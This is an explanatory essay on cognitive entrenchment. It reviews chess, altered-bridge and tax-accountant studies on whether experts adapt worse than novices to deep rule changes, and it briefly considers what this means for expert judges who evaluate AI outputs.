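# Cognitive entrenchment: do experts lose more than novices when a domain's deep rules change?

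## What is cognitive entrenchment, and what is a deep rule change?

Cognitive entrenchment is a high level of stability in the knowledge a person uses to make sense of a field. The management researcher Erik Dane named the idea in 2010, and other scholars have since used it to explain why experienced people can be slow to adapt when the workings of their field change. The worry is that someone who has spent years mastering one set of rules will stumble when the rules change, while a beginner, who has less to unlearn, will cope.

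### How experts organise their knowledge

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. An astrologer who reasons fluently about the stars but cannot predict anything is therefore not an expert, whatever their reputation. Experts organise their knowledge in schemas, which link the facts, causes and procedures of a domain, so that someone who recognises a situation also has an idea of what caused it and what to do next.

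The classic evidence comes from chess. In the 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. Their advantage comes from having learned a large stock of "chunks", small groups of pieces that often occur together, rather than simply from better memory. They can take in a whole chunk where a beginner sees separate pieces. Some advantage remains even on random boards, though it is often said to vanish. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields and found a correlation of .41 between expertise and recall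 of scrambled material, or .29 after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of weak results to stay unpublished). They explain this by noting that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even in a scrambled position, and experts know more patterns.

Chunks help players choose moves as well as remember positions, because players link some of them to the kinds of move that tend to be good. Masters who think aloud over a position come up with a few very good moves almost at once, while novices consider more moves with less direction. This knowledge is also quite specific to the openings a player uses. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a study of how players leave familiar openings, specialists perform about one standard deviation worse in positions from openings they don't play, so a grandmaster in such a position plays roughly like a master.

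Practice also changes the form of the knowledge. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, divides skill learning into two stages. In the declarative stage, the learner has facts and instructions and must interpret them each time. For example, a learner driver tells herself to check the blind spot before she changes lanes. In the procedural stage, the knowledge has become part of the procedures themselves, which Anderson models as "productions", rules that tie a condition to an action. Between the two stages, a series of small productions combines into a larger one, and the facts that the learner used to look up become part of the productions. Anderson calls this second process proceduralisation. The word is also used more loosely for the whole conversion, through practice, of stated knowledge into fast routines that run without deliberate recall.

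According to Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, people who know a problem domain have learned which step applies, so they don't have to search through the alternatives. But the routine becomes hard to inspect. Larrick and Feiler note that experts struggle to describe how they reach decisions, and that their accounts of their own strategies are often incomplete or inaccurate.

Chunks, schemas and routines work only while the domain stays the same, because they are built from what has gone together in the past. A person can build reliable ones only where the task is predictable and feedback is quick and clear. Under those conditions, skipping the search has almost no drawbacks. If someone then changes which actions are good, these shortcuts quickly lead the expert to what used to be the right answer.

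### Dane's definition

Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, defines cognitive entrenchment as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". In a passage quoted by Phan and Ngu (2021) in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, he suggests that this stability comes at least partly from how often experts use their schemas. On that view, the frequent use that makes experts quick also makes their schemas hard to change.

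In a theoretical review, Dane starts from earlier research suggesting that people become less flexible in solving problems, adapting and creating ideas as they gain expertise. He proposes entrenchment as a way to understand this trade-off. He does not think the loss is inevitable, because he argues that entrenchment also varies with a person's task environment and focus of attention. Other scholars have cited the paper about five hundred times. Because it is a review and not an experiment, it supports the claim that the idea is coherent and worth testing, but evidence that experts adapt badly has to come from other work.

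Dane defines entrenchment as a property of a person's schemas. Poor adaptation is its supposed effect, but either can occur without the other. Stable schemas do no harm to someone whose field never changes, and people can adapt badly for reasons unrelated to their schemas. Later writers do not always keep the two separate. Phan and Ngu, whose paper is conceptual like Dane's, apply the term to José Mourinho, a football manager whose recent results some journalists blamed on outdated methods, and to a student who insists on a History degree against her family's advice. Nobody measured either person's schemas, and the student may simply like History. Phan and Ngu also make the fair point that sticking with a familiar schema saves mental effort and is often the efficient choice.

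Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment that illustrates the idea. Wood and Lynch (2002) gave consumers information about a new allergy medicine. Those who already knew more about the domain learned less about the medicine's features than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing more to learn. When a cue marked the information as new, the more knowledgeable consumers learned more than the others, which suggests that their knowledge had reduced their motivation to learn rather than their ability.

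### Deep and surface changes

Some changes to a domain should not trouble an expert. In a simple card game for four players, one player leads a card and the others must follow suit if they can. The highest card of the suit led takes the trick, and whoever takes it leads the next one. Each player tries to take as many tricks as possible.

Now suppose the organisers print new packs in which hearts have become green lanterns and spades have become blue anchors. This is a surface change, one that alters names or appearance but leaves the good actions the same. Every old hand has an exact counterpart in the new pack, and the right card to play is the counterpart of the old one. An experienced player may hesitate for a while, because she used to recognise a strong suit at a glance and now has to read the cards, but everything she knows about when to play high and when to hold back still applies.

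Suppose instead that the pack stays the same and the organisers change one rule, so that the player to the left of the winner leads to the next trick. This is a deep rule change, meaning a change in the relations that decide which action is good. Under the old rule, the winner of a trick led the next one, so it could be worth playing an ace early to get the lead and then running a long suit. Under the new rule, a player who wins with that ace gives the lead to a neighbour. The cards look the same, but plans that depended on keeping the lead no longer work, and renaming the suits or cards would not turn the new game back into the old one.

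Some changes fall in between. If the lowest card took the trick instead of the highest, a player could in principle reverse the order of the cards in her head and carry on as before. This change is still deep by the definition above, because the ace goes from the best card to the worst. But converting old knowledge with a simple formula is easier than working out afresh what the lead is worth. Depth is therefore a matter of degree, and participants in two studies of deep changes may have faced quite different tasks.

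Under the entrenchment hypothesis, experts struggle because of their schemas, so a deep change, such as a new rule about the lead, should disrupt their play more than a surface change, such as new card faces. If anything unfamiliar upset them, both changes should be equally disruptive.

### Changed rules and the Einstellung effect

Psychologists also use "inflexibility" to describe the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one though no rule has changed. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that could all be solved by the same method, more than 80% of his participants kept using it on puzzles that had a shorter solution. On another puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles.

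Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, tested the effect on strong chess players. They asked each player to find the shortest win in a position that had both a famous five-move checkmate, which coaches teach to children, and a less familiar three-move one. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, compared with three of six international masters, two of eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters, the lowest rank in the group. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the famous mate no longer worked, every player below grandmaster found the shorter win. The familiar solution had reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, which is the gap between a candidate master and an average rated player. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions overestimated the candidate masters,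 guessing on average that 59% of them would find the shorter one.

The strongest players were the least affected, which is some evidence against the idea that rigidity simply grows with expertise, though these figures come from one position and 34 players.

The Einstellung effect differs from entrenchment after a deep rule change. In the chess experiment, the familiar mate still won the game, but the player missed a better solution. After a deep rule change, an action that used to be good is now bad. A player who uses the familiar mate wins and has no reason to look further, whereas a card player who keeps spending aces to gain a lead that now goes to her neighbour will start losing tricks. Bilalić and colleagues point out that people usually notice when old habits harm their performance on a new task and can then correct them, but that the Einstellung effect is notoriously hard for the person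 experiencing it to notice.

They also object to any use of rule-change studies as evidence about experts. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert, so a poor result shows only that skill in one domain does not carry over to a neighbouring one. Kilov (2021), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, defines a domain more loosely, and points out that the rules of chess have changed over time without each revision creating a new domain. This seems closer to ordinary usage, since a tax adviser is still a tax adviser on the day a new law takes effect. The objection still applies to reading a poor score under new rules as a sign of general mental rigidity, but it is much weaker against the narrower question of whether knowledge of the old rules helps or hinders under the new ones.

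### Larger drop, slower recovery, falling below

Writers on entrenchment often move between three claims as though they were one:

- Larger drop: experts lose more performance than novices when the rules change.
- Slower recovery: experts take longer than novices to regain what they lost.
- Falling below: experts end up performing worse than novices under the new rules.

Losing more points than novices, scoring below them, and recovering more slowly are different outcomes. Suppose experts score 80 and novices 50 before a rule change, and 60 and 45 after it. The experts have dropped 20 points and the novices 5, but the experts are still 15 points ahead and would fall below the novices only if they scored under 45. If the experts return to 80 after ten hands and the novices need twenty to return to 50, the experts have also recovered faster despite the larger drop.

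Experts start ahead, so if they score below novices after the change, their scores must also have dropped further. But experts can drop further and still score above novices, as the scores of 60 and 45 show. Slower recovery is independent of both outcomes. Detecting it requires testing both groups repeatedly after the change and allowing for the improvement novices would have made anyway, since they are still learning the basic game.

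Summaries can blur the difference between having more trouble than novices with a rule change and performing worse than them after it. Kilov uses "brittleness" for both experts' frequent inability to respond to changes and their occasional defeat by novices. Phan and Ngu cite a study of bridge players and a study of tax accountants together as evidence that experts may show a restricted ability "and/or unwillingness" to accommodate new rules. But according to Bilalić and colleagues, experts in the bridge study had more trouble than novices with deep changes and still outperformed them in the modified game.

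The differences matter for artificial intelligence because developers use people's judgements both to train systems and to check their work. In training, people compare or grade a system's outputs, and training then pushes the system towards the kind of output they preferred. In checking, someone reviews a finished piece of work before others rely on it. For specialised work such as a mathematical proof or a medical recommendation, the judges are usually experts in the field, who apply the same schemas and routines they use in their own practice. An AI system might produce good work that does not fit those schemas. Whether this affects a judge in the way that a rule change affects a player is an open question, but if it does, the three claims have different consequences. If experts only suffer a larger drop, their verdicts on such work would be less reliable than their record on ordinary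 work suggests, though perhaps still the best available. If they recover more slowly, errors would persist in the training signal for longer, even where judges get feedback. Developers would have reason to think they had hired the wrong judges only if experts fell below novices.

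## What happened when bridge players met altered rules?

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and compared how experts and novices coped. Writers on inflexible experts have cited the result ever since, usually in a sentence or two, but their descriptions of the experiment do not all agree.

### How bridge works

Bridge is a card game for four people in two partnerships. Each player gets 13 cards from an ordinary pack, and they play 13 tricks, which work as in the simple card game described earlier. Play goes clockwise, and the winner of each trick leads to the next. One suit may be trumps. A player who has run out of the suit led can play a trump, which beats any card of the other suits.

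Before play begins, the two sides bid in an auction for the right to choose the trump suit, or to play without one, by promising to take a certain number of tricks. Partners can't see each other's cards, so they also use their bids as a code to tell each other which suits they hold and how strong their hands are. The player who wins the auction for their side becomes the declarer. The declarer's partner, called the dummy, lays all 13 cards face up, and the declarer plays both hands. The other two players defend.

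The player with the lead chooses the next suit, and everyone else has to follow. Much of the skill in the play therefore lies in gaining the lead at a useful moment and keeping it from a dangerous opponent.

### The experiment and its reports

Frensch and Sternberg (1989), in *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, asked in their subtitle when it is "worse to know better". The chapter's headings cover what expertise is, its costs, and its relation to intelligence, which suggests a general argument that includes an experiment more than a standard laboratory report. Two more chapters followed, Frensch and Sternberg (1991), in *Skill-related differences in game playing*, and Sternberg and Frensch (1992), in *On Being an Expert*. The 1992 chapter's references include an unpublished 1989 manuscript by the same pair on expertise and flexibility.

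Later authors cite different chapters, with three different dates, for what is probably the same research rather than three independent findings. The account below relies on these later reports, which omit most of the figures.

The fullest description comes from Bilalić and colleagues, in the paper that also contains their chess experiment. Experts and novices played a modified game of bridge against a computer. Some modifications were perceptual (surface changes), and others altered the game's deep structure. The deep changes gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while the perceptual changes impaired the novices more. Bilalić and colleagues cite the 1991 chapter for the finding that the experts still outplayed the novices.

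A computer is a sensible opponent because it can apply a new rule from the first card. Human opponents would have to learn the new rules too, so a player might score well only because everyone else at the table was confused. However, the reports don't explain who or what played as the player's partner, or whether the program played equally well under every version of the rules.

They also omit how many people took part, how Frensch and Sternberg decided who counted as an expert, how they scored the play and how far the scores fell. These are serious gaps. An "expert" could be a club player with a few years' experience or a national champion, and the chess results suggest the two might behave quite differently, since grandmasters resisted a solution that misled nearly all the masters.

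The reports also don't describe how players recovered over time. Bilalić and colleagues mention "trouble with the adaptation", which could mean that experts lost more at first, took longer to regain what they had lost, or both. The experiment therefore gives some support to the claim that experts' performance drops more than novices' and is evidence against the claim that experts fall below novices. The published summaries don't justify a conclusion about whether experts recover more slowly.

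### Was the deep change about the lead or the bidding?

Accounts of the experiment differ on what the deep rule change was. Summaries often say that whoever played the lowest card to a trick, instead of whoever won it, led to the next. This would be a good example of a deep change, but the more careful retellings do not confirm it. Bilalić and colleagues mention only "deep structural changes", and Kilov refers to "various arbitrary rule changes" without listing any. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, instead reports that the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to a version of bridge with a new bidding procedure.

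These accounts may all be true. Kilov's wording suggests that Frensch and Sternberg tried several deep changes. If so, one could have concerned the lead and another the auction, and each later author could have picked a different example. Or someone may have misremembered the chapter and others copied the mistake.

Bidding is largely a matter of agreed conventions, and strong players know far more of these than beginners. If a new procedure makes a well-known opening bid impossible, the expert can no longer send a message that her partner would have understood at once, and many of the replies she has learned to that bid become useless too. A novice who knew only a few bids loses less. Once the auction is over, both can play their cards exactly as before.

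A new rule about the lead can leave the auction unchanged, but it upsets plans for the play on every trick. An expert who did badly after a change that disrupted the auction would have lost a shared code, whereas a new lead rule would have undermined her judgement of which card to play. Dane's idea of stable schemas could cover both losses, but someone could recover from one much faster than from the other.

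### One trick under two rules

Whether or not Frensch and Sternberg used it, the lowest-card rule is a useful example, because its effects can be followed card by card. Suppose that South is the declarer, that there are no trumps, and that South has the lead. The 13 hearts lie like this:

- South (declarer): ace, king, queen, jack, 5
- West (defender): 10, 8, 4
- North (dummy): 7, 2
- East (defender): 9, 6, 3

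Under the ordinary rule, South leads the ace. West plays the 4, dummy plays a small heart and East plays the 3. South wins the trick and so leads again, first with the king and then with the queen. Each defender started with three hearts and now has none left, so nobody can beat South's jack or 5, which win the fourth and fifth tricks. South has taken five tricks in a row without anyone else getting to lead. An experienced player sees this almost as soon as the dummy goes down, and hardly needs to think about which small heart dummy should play first, because both will lose to South's high cards anyway.

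Under the altered rule, the highest card still takes the trick, but whoever played the lowest card leads next. South again starts with the ace, and West again plays the 4. If dummy plays the 7, East's 3 is the lowest card on the table. South wins the trick, but East leads next and will probably choose a suit in which South is weak. South's remaining hearts are still high, but South can no longer play them one after another.

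If dummy plays the 2 instead, no one can play a lower heart, so the lead goes to dummy. The declarer plays dummy's cards and so still controls the next lead. The choice between the 7 and the 2, which made no difference under the old rule, now decides who leads.

Keeping the lead for another trick is harder. Suppose dummy leads the 7 of hearts and East plays the 6. If South plays the king and West plays the 8, South wins the trick, but East's 6 is the lowest card, so East leads next. If South instead plays the 5, the lowest heart still in play, South's side keeps the lead but West's 8 wins the trick. South has to decide whether the trick or the lead is worth more.

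The same holds whenever all four players follow suit. The highest and the lowest card must then come from different hands, so the winner of a trick can never lead to the next one. A partnership can still get both, if one partner wins the trick while the other plays the lowest card, but a single player can't. (The rule in its usual short form doesn't say what happens when someone has run out of the suit and throws away the 2 of another. An experimenter would have to settle that too.)

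Several ordinary habits of good play depend on the usual rule that whoever wins a trick leads to the next. One is "third hand high". Becker (2022) explains in *Bridge* that if a defender leads a low card and the next player also plays low, the leader's partner nearly always plays their highest card in the suit, so that the declarer can't win the trick with a low card. In Becker's example, East wins a spade lead with the ace and returns the queen of spades. Under the lowest-card rule, the ace would still win, but if everyone followed suit, East could not lead next. The lead might even go to the declarer, who could then switch to a different suit.

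The companion maxim is "second hand low", the advice to play a small card when the opponent on your right has just led one. Under the altered rule, the small card might give the player the lead, which she may or may not want. Following the maxim still means playing the same card, but the reasons for doing so have changed.

Good players don't follow these maxims mechanically, even in the normal game. In *Dont Follow rules blindly*, Sheinwold (1970) shows how doing so can go wrong, using a deal in which a defender played low in second position because he had been taught to. Sheinwold points out that general rules aren't enough to make someone an expert. Experts also know when to break a rule, which often depends on who will have the lead afterwards. The new lead rule would therefore upset both the maxims and an expert's knowledge of their exceptions.

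One expert habit would become a handicap under the altered rule. China Daily's *Declarer rule may save the day* (2017) notes that when declarers play a low card from their own hand, experts rarely choose their lowest, while less experienced players almost always do. Experts do this mainly to confuse the defenders, who use small cards to signal to each other. Under the altered rule, a declarer who plays the 4 while holding the 3 might give up the lead for a minor deception. A beginner who plays the 3 because it seems the natural card to throw away would keep the lead. The beginner's score could then hold up better than the expert's without the beginner having adapted to anything, because an existing habit happened to suit the new rule.

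Much of what the expert knows remains useful, however. An ace still beats a king, and a player can still work out how many cards of a suit remain by counting those played. The ways 13 cards tend to divide among the four suits also stay the same, because they depend only on the shuffle. An expert may misjudge the value of the lead for a while, but she can use all this knowledge from the first trick, so it would not be surprising if she went on beating people who had never learned it.

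### Which changes hurt the experts more?

Summaries of the results differ. Kilov, citing the 1992 chapter, reports that "experts were found to suffer more than novices from any rule change". Bilalić and colleagues, citing the 1989 chapter, report that experts suffered more from deep changes, while novices suffered more from perceptual ones.

Kilov's claim about "any rule change" might be compatible with Frensch and Sternberg's results. Perceptual changes, such as new names or pictures on the cards, leave the rules alone, so "any rule change" could reasonably be read as covering only the deep changes. But a reader who doesn't know about the perceptual condition will take Kilov to mean that experts coped worse with every alteration Frensch and Sternberg tried.

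The most important detail in the experiment is which changes hurt experts more than novices, because the entrenchment hypothesis predicts that deep changes in particular should trouble experts. If experts had suffered more from every change, they might just have had more points to lose or been more used to a particular pack of cards. Those explanations are harder to maintain if novices suffered more from the perceptual changes.

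The chapters' data would settle which summary is right. In the meantime, the summary by Bilalić and colleagues deserves more weight. It distinguishes the two kinds of change and gives a direction for each, and they are unlikely to have introduced such a reversal by accident. "Any rule change", on the other hand, is the sort of phrase a writer produces when condensing a more complicated result into one sentence. Bilalić and colleagues also had no reason to make the experiment look better than it was, since they reject it as evidence about experts because of their new-game objection.

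Kilov urges caution about the finding because bridge experts are not expected to handle arbitrary rule changes. He still concludes that the novices "were able to adapt to the new conditions more readily", which goes beyond his report that the experts suffered more. He also leaves out that the experts stayed ahead. A reader could easily think that the novices won, especially as the same passage then describes a study in which expert accountants did less well than novices with a new tax law.

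Wiley likewise compares only how hard the two groups found it to adapt, and suggests that the experts' highly proceduralised knowledge may have made them less flexible.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Bilalić and colleagues, Wiley, and Kilov discuss no replication of the bridge experiment. Almost twenty years after the 1989 chapter, Bilalić and colleagues surveyed the evidence on whether experts are flexible or inflexible and called it "sparse and unconvincing". The studies they discussed alongside the bridge experiment used quite different tasks, such as word puzzles on which knowledge of baseball suggested the wrong answer.

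One of those related results did not replicate. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than people with less experience of serving drinks at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The proposed explanation, similar to the one for bridge, was that years of carrying full glasses had fixed one way of seeing the problem. But Bilalić and colleagues note that a more controlled replication, published two years later, found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better. This shows that a similar finding, with an equally plausible explanation, could depend on how the experimenters set up the comparison, though it doesn't show that the bridge result is wrong.

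There is little research on bridge experts. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025), psychologists at Tianjin Normal University in China report that they searched Web of Science and Google Scholar for work on bridge, experts, memory and rules, and found only two articles on bridge experts' memory advantage, both from the 1970s. Their own experiments did not change the rules of play, so they are not a replication of Frensch and Sternberg's. But they show in some detail what bridge experts take in when they look at a hand, which is part of the knowledge that an altered rule would disturb.

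### What bridge experts see in a hand

The Tianjin team's experts had each played bridge for at least ten years, trained for more than 10,000 hours and reached the rank of National Master or higher, which in China requires a top-eight finish in a national tournament of the highest level. People in the comparison group knew playing cards but had never learned bridge. After exclusions, each group had 50 members.

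Everyone saw hands of 13 cards, laid out in four columns, for five seconds each. Players normally sort their cards by suit, and within each suit from high to low. Some hands in the experiment followed both habits, some were sorted only by suit, some only by rank, and some by neither. In one task, participants studied a series of hands, did a minute of subtraction and then had to say which hands they had seen before. In another, they rebuilt each hand from memory immediately after seeing it.

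Sorting the cards by suit made a large difference to the experts. In the recognition task, they beat the comparison group on a combined measure of speed and accuracy only when the cards were grouped by suit. In the recall task, they did better with every layout, by an average of between 14 and 27 percentage points, but sorting by suit helped them more than it helped the comparison group. Sorting by rank had no reliable effect on either group's accuracy.

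In the recall task, 88% of the experts said they had concentrated on memorising the honour cards, which are the ace, king, queen, jack and 10. Bridge players judge a hand's strength by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. The share of honours the experts recalled was 26 to 40 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. When the suits were mixed up, honours made up an unusually large part of what the experts got right, as if they were holding on to the most valuable cards when they couldn't remember everything.

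The experts' memory was less exact than this might suggest. In the recognition task, some test hands matched a studied hand except for one honour card, such as a jack of spades in place of the king. The experts did no better than chance at rejecting these hands, though they could usually tell when a hand was completely new.

The experimenters also told all participants to treat every card below the 10 as an "X", because experts concentrate on the honours and this strategy could have distorted the comparison. Treating low cards as interchangeable loses fairly little in ordinary bridge, but under the lowest-card rule it would lose essential information. In the heart suit above, dummy's 7 and 2 would both be an "X", yet the choice between them decides who leads to the next trick. If experts still noticed honours first under that rule, they would remember the cards that win tricks and neglect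 the ones that win the lead. The memory experiment did not test this, but it makes it easy to imagine experts running into trouble before they have considered any plan.

A second experiment, about a month later, tested 45 of the same experts. To separate the effects of the cards' familiar look from those of the abstract knowledge behind it, the researchers either made a surface change, altering the objects to which the suit and honour rules applied, or broke the rules themselves. According to *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts*, visual familiarity affected how well the experts recognised hands, while both familiarity and abstract knowledge contributed to recall.

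New card faces would therefore probably hurt an expert somewhat, even though every good play stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the report that perceptual changes hurt Frensch and Sternberg's novices more, since a novice has had less time to get used to the normal faces. Both results could be true, because remembering a hand is only one part of playing it, and an expert who recognises the cards more slowly may still know how to play them. The second memory experiment tested no novices, so it can't show how much new faces would have hurt them.

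## Did experienced accountants do worse than students under a new tax rule?

A 1991 study of tax accountants found that some very experienced practitioners did badly under conditions that helped students. Participants had to apply a court decision they had just read, and the practitioners fell behind only after the researchers tried to make this easier. Writers on inflexible experts often cite the study alongside the bridge experiment. They usually say that experienced professionals did worse than students after a new law replaced an old one, but the researchers' own summary mentions no new law.

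### Reasoning from a decided case

Tax advisers often have to reason by analogy, because statutes leave important terms open. Lewis (1996), in *Examination of the Effects of Experience and Missing Information*, a dissertation on American tax preparers, gives the example of "trade or business". Whether an activity counts as one affects which expenses a taxpayer can deduct, but neither the tax code nor the regulations define the term precisely. In 1941 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Eugene Higgins, who owned so many stocks, bonds and properties that he rented offices and hired staff to help manage them. The court decided that this was not a trade or business, because he only kept records and collected income from his investments.

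Suppose a retired dentist pays a bookkeeper to track her shares and wants to deduct the salary as a business expense. An adviser who has read about Higgins should notice that the dentist, like Higgins, just keeps records and collects income, so on the court's reasoning the salary does not qualify. Psychologists call this use of a solved case to settle a new one "analogical transfer".

In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) ran three experiments comparing students on an introductory tax course with experienced tax practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first experiment, everyone read a decided case and then worked on a new problem, the target problem. Some people read a case that was analogous to the problem, and others read one that was not. Participants might solve the problem from what they already know, so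 the analogous case has helped only if people who read it do better than those who read the other case.

Reading the relevant case helped practitioners and beginners equally, though only a little. Experience therefore didn't make the practitioners worse at learning from a case they had just read, but, perhaps more surprisingly, it gave them no advantage either.

### Help that made the experts worse

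In the other two experiments, Marchant and colleagues tried to increase transfer in two ways. One was to have participants process the decided case in a way that suited its later use. People tend to use what they have learned more readily if they studied it in the form they will need. With Higgins, for instance, an experimenter might ask readers to explain why his office costs did not count, rather than have them read the case for its general story. The other was to provide several analogous cases instead of one, so that readers could see what they had in common.

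In both experiments, the treatments increased transfer for the students, as intended, but unexpectedly reduced it for the experts.

When Marchant and colleagues examined the experts' answers more closely, they found that the problem came from the more experienced practitioners. The less experienced ones behaved as predicted. The researchers' explanation is that the treatments reminded the more experienced practitioners of a highly proceduralised rule, which then interfered with what they had just read.

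The dentist's bookkeeper shows how this could happen. A practitioner who has deducted staff wages for hundreds of businesses hardly needs to think about whether wages are deductible. If an experimenter gets her to concentrate on cases about wages and office rent, the familiar rule and its usual answer may come to mind more strongly. A student has no such routine, so the same exercise draws his attention to the court's reasons, and he applies them because he has little else to rely on.

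This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They had expected the treatments to help everyone, and divided the experts by experience only when looking for why the treatments hadn't. Experts can also be divided by age, seniority or specialism, and one of these divisions might match the results by chance. The pattern did appear in two experiments, which makes the experts' drop itself less likely to be a fluke. Researchers could test the explanation directly by reminding only some practitioners of the usual rule, having predicted in advance that the reminder would make the most experienced do worse.

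Marchant and colleagues support their account by citing Frensch and Sternberg's 1989 chapter on bridge as a demonstration that this kind of inflexibility is a drawback of expertise. Later writers who cite the two studies together have less independent support than they may think, because Marchant and colleagues collected their own data in the tax experiments but interpreted them partly in light of the bridge experiment.

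The practitioners' expertise is also in some doubt. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, argue that years on the job are a poor substitute for measured skill in many accounting tasks, because accountants rarely find out whether a technical judgement was right. Firms also keep and promote people for reasons other than technical skill, such as a talent for attracting clients. Two members of the tax team, Garry Marchant and Urton Anderson, commented on an earlier version of that paper, so they knew of the problem.

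Davis and Solomon add that performance may rise with experience and then fall. A partner who no longer does a task may have forgotten things that a more junior colleague uses every week. This could explain why the most senior practitioners scored poorly overall, but it does not easily explain why extra help made them worse. Someone who had forgotten how to read a case should have benefited from a reminder, as the students did. Proceduralisation better explains the harm from extra help.

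### How a court case turned into a new law

The best-known retellings of the study differ from the researchers' summary, and the later ones differ more. In *Expertise as mental set* (1998), Wiley wrote that the expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply what they had just read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. In this version the information is new to the participants, but the law could have been in force for decades.

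Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, writes that new rules interfered with the experts' reasoning, while the students learned quickly and improved. Marchant and colleagues instead blame an old rule for interfering with new information. Elsewhere in the paper, Trinh cites the study as evidence that experts respond slowly when instructions change. The researchers do not report in their summary how fast anyone learned.

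Two years later, Kilov reported in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that novices coped better than expert accountants with a new tax law that had made an earlier rule about deductions obsolete. This account no longer mentions the decided case. Similar wording could have led to the change. "New information about a law" differs from "information about a new law" only in the position of "new", and a law that disqualifies some standard deductions sounds much like one that replaces the rule allowing them.

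None of the three mentions that experience made no difference in the first experiment, or that the less experienced practitioners responded to the treatments as expected. The study found that the most senior tax experts struggled under particular treatments, but a reader of the three would conclude that tax experts in general struggle with new law.

Whether a rule changes through a court decision or a new law also affects what the results can show. The Higgins decision left the ordinary wage rule intact, so an adviser could still correctly deduct wages for shops and factories. She only had to recognise that a certain kind of client fell outside the rule. In 1942 Congress changed the statute to let investors deduct the kind of expenses Higgins had claimed, so an adviser who had learned the court's answer had to drop it for every investor.

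It isn't obvious whether an exception to a rule is harder to adapt to than a replacement. An expert facing an exception has to keep her routine and also notice when not to use it. If the rule is replaced, she has to drop the routine altogether, but she knows that the rule has gone, and a large firm will probably tell her so repeatedly. She could do badly with an unfamiliar exception in the middle of an experiment and still cope well with a statute that her colleagues had been discussing for months. The reverse is also possible, because a replaced rule is wrong in every case it used to cover, so old habits have more chances to cause mistakes.

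The tax study does resemble a deep rule change in one way, because the familiar rule apparently gave the accountants the wrong answer. In the chess experiment on the Einstellung effect, the familiar mate still won the game. The tax result is some evidence that an established routine can keep people from applying a correct but less familiar principle, which is the mechanism the entrenchment hypothesis depends on.

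Experts probably did worse than students in this study, unlike in the bridge experiment. The change in transfer alone does not show this, because the experts could have lost some of their advantage and still been ahead. But Wiley reports that the experts were less likely than novices to get the answer right, and Marchant and colleagues refer to the more experienced experts' "poor performance". However, the task involved using precedents, and the law had not changed.

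These results don't show how quickly experts recover. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups a series of problems under the new rule and tell them how they were doing.

### What the same team found two years later

Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1993) returned to the subject in *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument*, asking more broadly which kinds of similarity people rely on and whether the result they want affects which cases they use.

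In the first study, 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals analysed three tax cases and then resolved a problem. In the control condition, all three cases were unrelated to the problem. In the other condition, one case was unrelated, one shared only surface features with the problem, and one shared only its structure. For the retired dentist, a surface match might be a case about another dentist who sold her old equipment. The Higgins case would be a structural match because the legally important facts are the same, although it did not involve a dentist.

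Professionals and students both relied heavily on the structural match and hardly at all on the surface match, so both groups picked out the relevant principle from among distracting cases. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that experienced accountants cannot learn from a case they have just read. The explanation for the 1991 results could still hold, because a familiar rule can interfere only when it points to a different answer, and the 1993 problem may not have triggered such a rule. But the 1993 results suggest that the earlier difficulty depended on a particular combination of problem, treatment and habit.

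The second study was much larger, with 128 professionals and 146 students, who each analysed four cases before resolving a problem. This time the researchers varied the outcomes of the cases. These outcomes affected both what participants predicted for the problem and how much they drew on the structural and surface matches. They relied on a case more when the structural match's outcome agreed with their prediction. Marchant and colleagues conclude that practical considerations can override similarity when people use analogies in an adversarial field.

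The 1991 results may have another explanation. Tax advisers may have to defend a client's position against the tax authority, so when a case goes against the client, part of their job is to look for ways it differs from the client's situation. If the senior practitioners thought they were being asked for the best argument for a deduction, they might have resisted an unhelpful precedent more firmly the more thoroughly the treatments made them think about it. Students on an introductory course have had little practice at arguing for clients. On this reading, the experts would have been doing a different task from the one the researchers intended, and their answers would be weak evidence of how rigid their knowledge was.

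### Experience in other tax studies

Other researchers have found that experience helps people judge which cases matter. Magro and Nutter (2012), in *Evaluating the Strength of Evidence*, asked participants to assess how relevant and how strong tax authorities, such as court decisions and official rulings, were for a client. The more experienced participants used more analogical reasoning when they assessed relevance, which Magro and Nutter describe as contrary to prior research.

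The more experienced people were also better described as judging an authority's relevance and source together, instead of counting each as a separate point in its favour. A Supreme Court decision carries great weight, but only if it deals with the client's problem. Someone who adds marks for a prestigious court to marks for relevance will overrate a Supreme Court decision about something else.

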